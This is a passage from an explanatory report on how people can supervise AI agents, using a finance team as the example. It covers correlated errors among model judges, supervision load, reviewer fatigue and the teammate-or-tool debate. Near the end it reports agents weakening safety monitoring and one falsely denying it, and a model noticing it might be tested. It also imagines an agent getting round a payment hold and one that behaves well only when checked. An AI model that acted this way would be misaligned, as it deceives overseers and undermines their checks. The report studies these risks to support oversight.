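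| Correlation (*r*) | Errors that get past both, out of 100 | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.42 | 11 | 46% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 24% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better, and found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies. A second checker whose misses correlate this much with the first's still helps, but more than twice as many errors get past both as when their misses are unrelated.

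Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Models from the same company did too, which suggests using a checker from a different company.

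The 2026 results weaken that advice. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges from different companies were about as correlated with each other (0.42) as judges within Google's Gemini family (0.40). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities and found correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, with no detectable difference between models from the same family and models from different families. In the judging study, mixing leading models with weaker ones did make the panel more independent, but a more independent panel did not always give the most accurate majority vote.

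Adding more models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated how many independent judges a panel is really worth. For *k* judges with an average correlation *r*, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of about 0.38, two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, nine are equivalent to 2.2, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6. The best single judge clearly beat the panel of nine on two of the three datasets, and the panel was ahead by only 0.2 percentage points on the third.

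*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same when 15 models voted on each answer. The vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

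Judges can share errors even when they are confident. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers gave three language models 83 cases in which one automated judge had been confidently wrong. The panel's median verdict repeated the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Such broad agreement may mean that the official answer is wrong, but the study of small models checked for this and found that suspect answers explained little of the shared error.

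Most of these studies used short questions with fixed answers, so the correlations could differ for agents that check payments. They may be higher, because two models that read the same false supplier record will agree even if they have nothing else in common. A phone call to the supplier may therefore be a better check than another model's opinion.

### Whether trust spreads

Opinions about an agent can pass between people too. If the clerk trusts the invoice agent and the manager trusts the clerk's judgement, the manager may check the agent's work less, despite having seen little of it. Distrust could spread the same way after one embarrassing mistake.

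There is little direct experimental evidence on how errors pass between team members. Guo, Yang and Shi had 15 pairs of people search for targets with two drones and modelled how each person's trust in each drone changed. The model included both a person's own experience with a drone and what they learned indirectly through their partner. It predicted trust better than a simpler baseline, which is consistent with the idea that trust spreads. But the pairs worked on the same task with the same drones, and a model that fits well can't establish how much one partner's opinion changed the other's. A stronger test would give people identical experience of an agent, vary only what a colleague says about it, and measure how many errors they then catch.

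A person's distrust of one machine can also spread to another. In 2010 Keller and Rice had people monitor gauges with separate automated aids. The participants tended to treat the aids as one system, so an unreliable aid lowered their reliance on a reliable one. If the matching agent raises too many false alarms, the manager may start to ignore valid warnings from the payment agent.

The urn experiment suggests that if the manager asks in a meeting whether everybody is happy with the invoice agent, the rest of the team may follow the first two answers. The manager will learn more by asking each person separately which errors they have seen and how many of the agent's payments they checked against something other than its own record.

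## How many agents one person can supervise, and from what position

Checking an agent's work against something other than its own record takes time, and that time limits how many agents one person can supervise. Robotics researchers have estimated such limits since the early 2000s. Their method works better for machines that stop or go visibly wrong when they need help than for agents that make errors without any visible sign. The limit also depends on when the supervisor steps in, because setting a rule once takes less time than approving every payment.

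### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Estimating it requires two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work acceptably while the person ignores it, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used as a measure of the robot's autonomy. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again. The estimate is

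fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the supervisor's attention. During those 20 minutes the supervisor can help four other agents for 5 minutes each, so one person can supervise five agents (20/5 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that a vehicle may also have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs help. They added this waiting time (*WT*) to the estimate:

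fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If waiting and regaining context add 5 minutes to each intervention, the supervisor can handle only three agents (20/10 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell meant this as an upper limit, not a forecast. With five agents and no waiting, the supervisor in the example is busy for all 25 minutes of every cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three agents would take 60 per cent of the supervisor's time and four would take 80 per cent, so by that standard the limit is three even if no agent waits. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

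Busier operators also leave vehicles waiting longer, as *Modeling Workload Impact* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found. A company that measures waiting times with three agents will therefore underestimate them for six.

### Experiments with robots and drones

In *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004), groups of eight people raced for prize money in a simulated maze. Each person had 18 robots and had to find ten targets. The researchers measured the average number of robots active at once.

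| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

More capable robots and an easier maze both raised the number of robots one person could supervise. The low-resolution screen, which people had to scroll, lowered it by 16 to 23 per cent even though the robots were the same. The number of agents a person can supervise therefore varies, even for one kind of agent.

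Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting the robots run without a person. The figures were too high, because in practice people stepped in early when they saw trouble coming and set short goals when they didn't trust the robots with long ones. A company that times how long its invoice agent runs before stopping could likewise overestimate how many agents one supervisor can handle.

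Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Once operators turned to a drone's problem, they took an average of 82 seconds to deal with it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. When the researchers included these delays, their estimate of how many drones one operator could supervise fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the computer helped.

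The reduction was 36 per cent even in the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In another version, the computer warned of busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but operators' failure to notice problems was clearly the largest source of delay.

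Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed studies in which the limit for one operator ranged from one or two drones to 12 cruise missiles. The 12 missiles navigated by themselves and needed only high-level decisions from the operator. One estimate for combat drones was about five. Cummings and colleagues warned that the numbers are hard to compare because the studies defined "control" differently and differed in how much the machines did alone.

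The studies' findings also differed on whether operators should approve each action in advance or only be able to veto it. One study found approval better for up to four drones, while another found that a veto could improve performance. Operators may also approve plans without checking them carefully. In a study where operators could accept or reject each proposed plan, they became used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and they attacked more false targets at higher levels of automation.

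*ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for running several coding agents at once and recorded how many agents people felt comfortable supervising. This number could be well above the number they can supervise effectively, because people's confidence is a poor predictor of the errors they catch.

### Errors that never ask for attention

In the fan-out estimate, neglect time ends when a machine's performance becomes unacceptable. A robot that hits a wall stops, so its operator can usually tell. An agent that has saved a wrong account number keeps drafting payments, so its neglect time seems to continue. If a company measured neglect time by requests for help, and each agent asked for 5 minutes of help once in an eight-hour day, the formula would allow 97 agents per supervisor (480/5 + 1). The supervisor would have no time to look for problems the agents hadn't reported.

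The supervisor also needs time for checks that no agent asks for. If these take 5 minutes per agent in each cycle of the earlier example, the limit falls from five agents to three. If waiting and regaining context take another 5 minutes, it falls to two (20/15 + 1 = 2.3). How long the checks should take depends on how many errors the company is willing to miss, which the formula does not include.

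The formula also assumes that the machines are similar and independent. The finance team's agents all use the same supplier record, so one wrong entry can cause several of them to fail at once, when the supervisor is already busy tracing the error. But a supervisor who moves from the invoice agent to the matching agent is often still looking at the same invoice and may need little time to regain context. An organisation can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

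### More requests, less review

Requiring agents to ask for approval seems to solve the problem of silence, but each request uses some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when that attention runs out. The model has a filter that gives each action a risk score and either lets it through or sends it to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until they have reviewed *C* requests. After that, the chance of catching the *n*th request, if it is dangerous, is

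1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)

but never less than 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer has a 60 per cent chance at the 45th request and only a 20 per cent chance from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by a coding agent, such as deleting files or releasing software.

| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Best share of actions to send for approval | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
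|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, dangerous actions got through more often when every action was sent to the reviewer than when about two-thirds were. The additional requests were mostly for safe actions, and reviewing them tired the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrived. But if the filter couldn't tell safe actions from dangerous ones at all, reviewing everything would be best, because each additional review would still have at least a 20 per cent chance of catching a dangerous action.

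This result comes from a simulation. Turan states that it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. The model also doesn't let reviewers recover by taking a break. The best shares would be different in most workplaces, because Turan chose difficult cases and judged two-thirds of them to need approval or blocking. In the finance team, where perhaps four payments in 200 are false, the best share could be much lower.

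Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of a routine one. 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

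The decline supports Turan's assumption that review gets worse as requests accumulate, though testers who had seen many requests may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue. But Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh, so shorter queues alone would not have made them good reviewers.

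Anthropic used the experiment to argue for its own alternative, an automatic filter that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to count a click on "approve" as a check. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

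### Oversight saturation

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. According to the report, overtrust, fatigue and loss of skill then weaken the overseers' checks, and this can go on long before anything visibly fails.

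Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Automatic rules could handle low-risk, easily reversed actions, while people handle the serious or unusual ones. Turan's model also suggests sending people fewer requests, but a fixed limit has the advantage of not relying entirely on the filter that selects those requests.

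The recommendations come from an analysis of existing research, and the report doesn't test them together. Each has a drawback. Slower agents delay payments, and extra reviewers may each put in less effort if they check the same work. In the finance team, the manager might review at most 40 payments in a session and leave the rest for the next day. That would protect the manager's attention only if the finance director accepted that some suppliers would be paid late.

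### Before, during and after the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervised coding agents. They found four kinds of oversight, each done at a different time.

| When the person steps in | What developers did | A possible equivalent in the finance team |
|---|---|---|
| Prior limits, before giving the agent a task | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | Bar payments to any account that the clerk hasn't confirmed |
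| Joint planning, before the agent carries out the task | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces | Agree how the invoice agent will treat a supplier's new credit notes |
| Live monitoring, while the agent works | Glanced at its log and stopped it if it ran unusually long | Watch the drafts appear and stop the agent if they look wrong |
| Later review, after it has finished | Read the changed code and ran tests | Check the batch at four o'clock |

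The choice strongly affects how many agents one person can supervise. When a person watches an agent continuously, neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one. Olsen and Wood make the same point about driving a car. A prior limit takes time to set up and maintain, but it then applies to every payment without anyone's attention. However, somebody has to foresee the error, and an agent may not follow a limit that exists only as a written instruction, so a payment system that refuses unconfirmed accounts is safer than an instruction not to use them.

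Few of the developers monitored agents live. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some developers also found that correcting an agent midway worked badly and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Stopping the payment agent and starting again is possible only before it has sent the money.

Later review was the form of oversight the developers discussed most. It was hard because they hadn't written the code and had to read it again after each correction, and they used four shortcuts:

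- They took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of material rather than laziness. They didn't count the errors that got through, so the interviews can't show how much harm each shortcut does. But the second is risky wherever silent errors are common, and with the fourth, supervisors skip checking the work they are least able to check.

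The sample was also narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all used agents regularly. The division into before, during and after partly reflects the interview questions. People who give an agent a whole day's work may need to monitor it more than these developers did.

People may give joint planning more careful attention than individual approvals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of requests for permission. The rates aren't directly comparable, because people may reject a plan over taste and most requests are probably harmless. But someone reading a plan has a real choice to make, whereas by the hundredth request they may only want to get on with the work. Reviewing a plan can't show whether the agent will later depart from it, or whether an otherwise sound plan relies on a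 forged invoice.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

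Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned to recognise problems. On this interpretation, they supervise as much as before but at a different time, and to oversee the agent effectively they must be ready to intervene but need not approve every step.

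Experienced users may interrupt more only because they no longer approve each step and so have more occasions to interrupt, not because they watch more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that these users grant agents much more freedom without intervening much more often. They still leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

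Users' reasons for interrupting don't settle the question. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Others had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Many interruptions therefore had nothing to do with catching an error. Also, a language model sorted the reasons, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the conversations by hand for privacy reasons.

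We also can't assume that the same people changed, because users who reach 750 sessions may have been more skilled or more trusting from the start. Researchers would need to know how many errors the agents made and how many each group caught to choose between the two interpretations. The data do show that people often stop approving individual actions when they have the choice. Since August 2026, automatic screening has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic plans, so many new users no longer begin by approving each step.

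The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps someone supervising several agents, because an agent that asks a good question shows where it needs attention. But an agent can ask only about uncertainties it detects, so the invoice agent won't ask whether an invoice is forged if it sees no sign of forgery.

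### Five ways to arrange the team

A company also has to decide where the supervisor fits among the agents. In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect, though not necessarily with AI agents or in an office. "Inferred" means it is reasonable to expect the effect based on other findings.

| Arrangement | Attention | Responsibility | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | Tested: people stopped 14% of dangerous commands, and fewer after many requests | Inferred: the person authorises everything but may treat approval as a formality | Inferred: an error stops before other agents use it, if the person notices |
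| The person checks second, after a machine or colleague | Tested: people found fewer of the defects a robot had missed than people working alone did | Tested: people felt no less responsible | Inferred: other agents may already have built on the error |
| The person supervises a coordinating agent | Inferred: there is less to read, but the person knows less about how the work was done | Inferred: people may blame the coordinator | Tested only among agents: results conflict, and may depend on whether the coordinator checks what it receives |
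| The person works as a peer | Tested: people edited a shared text less with an AI partner than with a human one | Inferred: people may shift some blame to the agent | Inferred: the person can question an error early, but can also adopt it |
| The person keeps a share of the task | Tested: keeping more control preserved understanding, but other manual work drew attention away from monitoring | Inferred: colleagues can see what the person contributed | Inferred: the person's own evidence can expose an error, if it doesn't come from the agents |

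No single experiment has compared all five, so the table can't be used to rank them. The tested entries come from studies that used different tasks, and some of those studies measured something other than errors caught.

When a supervisor works through a coordinating agent, the other agents' work still needs checking, even though there seems to be only one agent to look after. If the coordinator reports that 200 payments are ready and all checks have passed, the supervisor knows no more about the accounts than before. The arrangement is safer if the coordinator passes on the evidence for the few payments that matter most and the supervisor can open the originals.

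A person who works as a peer also needs to be able to pause the agents, not just send them messages. Reid and colleagues describe four agents that were organising an event in mid-2025. One invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't. They stopped only when a person intervened. This is one incident, but it shows why a clerk who works beside the agents shouldn't have to rely on messages alone.

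The mixed evidence on keeping a share of the task suggests that it matters which share the person keeps. In the cockpit experiment, the manual work competed with the monitoring, whereas the people in Endsley and Kiris's study kept part of the decision. A finance manager who prepares the annual budget while the agents work is in the same position as the people in the cockpit experiment. A clerk who confirms suppliers' new accounts by phone is closer to the people in Endsley and Kiris's study, because the calls produce evidence about the payments.

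The finance team could combine several of these arrangements. The payment system could hold every payment to a new account, the clerk could phone those suppliers, and the manager could review the clerk's notes and a sample of the other payments. If six payments in a batch of 200 go to new accounts and each call takes 5 minutes, the clerk needs half an hour, whether three agents or ten prepared the batch. These calls would not catch a duplicate invoice or goods that never arrived. Each of those errors needs its own check, and the company should include that time in its estimate before adding another agent.

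## Where an AI agent differs from a human team member

The advice so far treats an AI agent rather like a colleague whom the manager can brief, question and check. Much of it rests on research about human teams, and researchers disagree about whether a machine can be a team member at all. The disagreement matters for supervision because some findings about teams depend only on how work and information pass between members, while others depend on members' motives.

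### Teammate or tool

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined computers as people's partners and Douglas Engelbart imagined them as tools that extend a person's abilities.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* that people working together must be able to predict one another, and to redirect one another when priorities change. They must also maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge and assumptions they share. And they make a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and to tell the others if they are dropping out. For example, a driver rushing somebody to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving.

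Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into such an agreement. At best, they thought, agents might one day join a team as a novice or a young child does. They also warned that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had named two basic requirements. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. The finance manager can test both without deciding whether the payment agent is a teammate, for instance by changing a payment date and checking whether the agent uses the new one.

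In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass rejected the teammate idea, arguing that people who hear a robot called a teammate expect it to fill a human role and react badly when it can't. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, agrees and adds that computers are never legally or morally responsible for anything. He also thinks the metaphor leads to worse designs. One team had a rescue robot describe its video to the operators in text messages, although they would have learned more, and faster, by watching the video. By the same reasoning, a message from the invoice agent that it has "checked the accounts" is less useful to the manager than a list of old and new account numbers side by side.

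Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No "AI" in Teams*, call Groom and Nass's argument circular, because Groom and Nass define teammates as human and then conclude that machines can't be teammates. They think an AI system can belong to a team without pretending to be human, as long as its users know its limits. Groom and Nass also held that trust requires both sides to suffer if it breaks down. Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that an AI system can be vulnerable too, since it may depend on input that it can't monitor. This reply is weaker than their first, because if the clerk gives the payment agent a wrong date, the agent's output gets worse but only the company and its suppliers lose anything.

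McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, asked other researchers in an online forum whether machines are tools or teammates. Nancy Cooke, whose laboratory ran the drone experiments, defended the word "teammate" on different grounds, citing interdependence, separate roles and a common goal, much as the National Academies committee did. She suggested thinking of a machine as a member of another species. Michael Rayo, another researcher in the forum, warned that "tool" is also misleading because it hides how a machine's output shapes its users' thinking.

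Interdependence is a good reason to apply research on who needs which information and when, because the invoice agent's mistakes affect the manager whatever the agent is called. But it gives no reason to expect that an agent will work harder to avoid blame, or will warn the others when its work departs from the team's aims. The experiment with the "AI employee" label provides some support for Shneiderman's concern about responsibility, though only among managers whose companies already listed agents on a chart.

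### Mixed teams against people or AI alone

Supporters of teaming often expect people and AI together to outperform either alone. Researchers call this synergy, and distinguish it from augmentation, in which a person does better with AI than without it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and used AI agents to search for the studies and extract the data. The table gives differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

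| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Studies | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, the experiments found augmentation but no synergy. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.53 means that a person with AI would outscore a person without it about 65 times in 100. A difference of −0.35 means that about 60 times in 100, the pair would score lower than the better of the two working alone.

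The 2024 analysis also found that the combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better. One research group in the analysis found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

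A simple calculation shows how a checker can make results worse. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly changes a share *o* of its correct answers, the combination is right in

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *o*

of cases. Suppose the finance agents get 196 of 200 payments right. A manager who corrects half of the four bad payments saves two. If the same manager wrongly changes 2 per cent of the good ones, that spoils about four, and the batch ends up with six bad payments instead of four. The better the agent, the more correct work there is to spoil. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists similar failures, including rejecting correct advice because one doesn't understand it and intervening where the AI is already better.

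This does not justify removing the supervisor. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The finance clerk can phone a supplier before changing anything, so a mistaken doubt leads to an unnecessary call rather than an incorrect payment. The meta-analyses also compare overall performance, but a supervisor who stops one large fraud and delays three small payments may save the company money even if the share of correct payments falls.

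The averages should not decide any particular case either, because results varied greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss in the 2026 analysis is based on 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors may remain.

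Both analyses give some support to dividing the work between people and AI. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain could have been due to chance. By 2026, the researchers found significantly better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work. Those experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

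### What an AI member does to the rest of the team

The meta-analyses don't show what happens inside a team, but *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on this and concluded that adding an AI member often reduces coordination, communication and trust. Its evidence includes the drone experiments with the synthetic pilot. In a simulated emergency, all-AI teams did best and mixed teams did worst. In a video game, replacing one human player with an AI agent led to more coordination failures and less effort from the remaining people, especially in teams of low or medium skill.

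Trust in AI members also tends to fall over time because people expect too much at first, whereas in human teams it usually grows. A manager who starts out believing that the matching agent checks everything should lose some trust, but the loss is harmful if the manager also stops passing on information the agent needs.

Schmutz and colleagues are cautious about this evidence because participants in some experiments were working with a hidden person, and many of the "AI teammates" were closer to tools. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies, most of them about roles and coordination. Far fewer cover how teams form or how they improve over the long term, so there is little evidence on how people come to trust an agent over months of daily work.

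Two large field experiments give a more favourable picture. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) studied 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side.

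People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. Their proposals balanced technical and commercial ideas, whereas without AI the research staff leaned towards technical solutions and the commercial staff towards commercial ones. The AI mainly improved the ideas people generated. It did little to help them choose among those ideas, and choosing is closer to what a supervisor does.

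The other is the advertising experiment in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, in which people with an AI partner edited less and delegated more. The paper's October 2026 version covers 2,234 people and 11,024 advertisements. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could do everything its human partner could except submit the finished advertisement. People with an agent submitted 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than people paired with another person. Human pairs still submitted about a third more in total than a person with an agent, because each pair had two workers.

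Independent raters scored the mixed teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. When the researchers ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. The mixed teams' advertisements were also more similar to one another.

Neither experiment tested AI working alone, so neither can show synergy, and the advertising study had no people working alone either. Both used models available in 2024 and measured the quality of the work, not how many of the AI's errors people caught. The experiments show that a person with AI can replace some of what a second person contributes, but a company that removes the second person for this reason also loses someone who might have noticed a mistake.

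### Penalties and copies

A clerk who approves payments without checking them risks losing a bonus or a job, and knows it. A company can't deter an agent this way. It can change the agent's instructions, restrict its access or replace it, but only after somebody has found an error. People loaf less when others can identify their work, but there is no reason to think that logging an agent's name will make it more careful.

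The same difference makes agents easier to question. *Collaborating with AI Agents* points out that AI partners do not take offence or need encouragement. A manager who rechecked every payment by an experienced clerk might damage their working relationship, but rechecking the payment agent's work carries no such risk.

A company can also run many copies of one agent, which it can't do with a person. Suppose that ten clerks each have a one in ten chance, independently, of misreading a new rule on credit notes. On average one clerk will misread it, and the other nine may notice that something is wrong. Now suppose that ten copies of one agent each have the same chance of misreading the rule, but either all misread it or all read it correctly. The average number of misreadings is still one, but when the copies are wrong, there is no correct copy whose work would reveal the mistake.

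In practice, copies of an AI agent are not perfectly uniform, though even models from different companies make many of the same errors. However, a supervisor can fix all the copies with a single correction to their shared instructions.

### Speed and uneven skill

An agent can work without the limit that a human colleague's pace puts on how much there is to check. If the invoice agent wrote a 100-word explanation for each of 200 payments, the manager would have 20,000 words to read, which would take about 80 minutes at 250 words a minute. Shorter explanations would save time, but the manager would then depend on the agent's choice of what to include.

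Klein and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wanted machines to alert people to the most important changes without overwhelming them with minor messages. The usual solution, an alarm at a fixed threshold, tends to go off too early or too late. They described aircraft automation that compensated for ice on a wing without telling the crew, who might learn of the ice only when the system was near its limit. An invoice agent that keeps guessing at unreadable figures could likewise hide a growing problem with the scans until its guesses start to be wrong.

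People also predict what a colleague will do by asking what they would do themselves, but Klein and colleagues noted that this usually doesn't work with machines. A manager can safely assume that a clerk who can explain the tax treatment of a complicated foreign invoice will notice a bill dated next year. The same assumption about an agent may be wrong, because an agent's skills can be very uneven. Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier", and the advertising agent, which helped with text but not with images, is a mild example. The manager therefore needs to test an agent on each kind of work separately, including the easy kinds.

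### The assumption of good faith

Team research largely assumes that members want the team to succeed. Lyons and colleagues list shared goals as a feature of effective teams, and the risk they discuss is that one member is less motivated than the others. Carter-Browne and colleagues exclude people with incompatible goals from their definition of a team. The findings on shared mental models and speaking up come mostly from crews and groups whose members had no reason to mislead one another.

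Human teams can include a thief, so companies protect themselves with audits and with rules that nobody may both create and approve a payment. These safeguards come from accounting. Research on team cognition offers little guidance on a member who hides what they are doing.

An agent's work can depart from the team's goal without anything like malice. Its instructions may be out of date, or its training may have rewarded something that only resembles what people want. If the payment agent's instructions tell it to clear the whole batch by four o'clock, a hold placed by the clerk keeps it from finishing that task, and the agent might find a way around the hold.

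In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one of them then falsely denied it. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model often considered the possibility that it was being tested. These reports make it unsafe to assume, as the Basic Compact does, that an agent will tell the rest of the team when it departs from the agreed work and will describe its own actions truthfully. If the manager wants to know whether the payment agent released a held payment, he or she should check a bank record that the agent can't edit. The reports don't establish that agents generally work against their users, or that the agents involved had a hidden plan.

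### What a clean record can show

People usually come to trust a colleague after seeing them do good work for a long time. A record of an agent's work is also useful, but what it shows depends on whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Suppose the manager checks 300 payments and finds no errors. The table's starting figures are invented, and the others are calculated from them.

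| What the agent may be like | Probability before the checks | Probability after 300 correct payments |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 90% | 98.4% |
| Wrong on 1% of payments, checked or not | 9% | 0.5% |
| Correct when there are signs of a check, unreliable otherwise | 1% | 1.1% |

The checks nearly rule out ordinary unreliability. But an agent that works properly only when there are signs of a check would also have produced 300 correct payments, so another thousand checks of the same kind would not expose it.

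People also behave better when somebody is watching. But a clerk with ten years' experience has handled thousands of payments that nobody was expected to check, and if those had been wrong, someone would probably have noticed some of them. The clerk also remains the same person, while an update can change an agent so that its old record no longer applies.

The record is better evidence if the agent cannot tell which payments the manager will examine. The manager could choose them at random after the agents have finished and compare them with what suppliers and the bank report. If the results stay good, the manager has a reason to check fewer small, routine payments. Good results are a much weaker reason to let the payment agent change its own permissions or edit the log, since an agent that did either could also spoil the evidence the manager uses to decide whether to trust it.

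## Training, handovers and checks that keep people attentive

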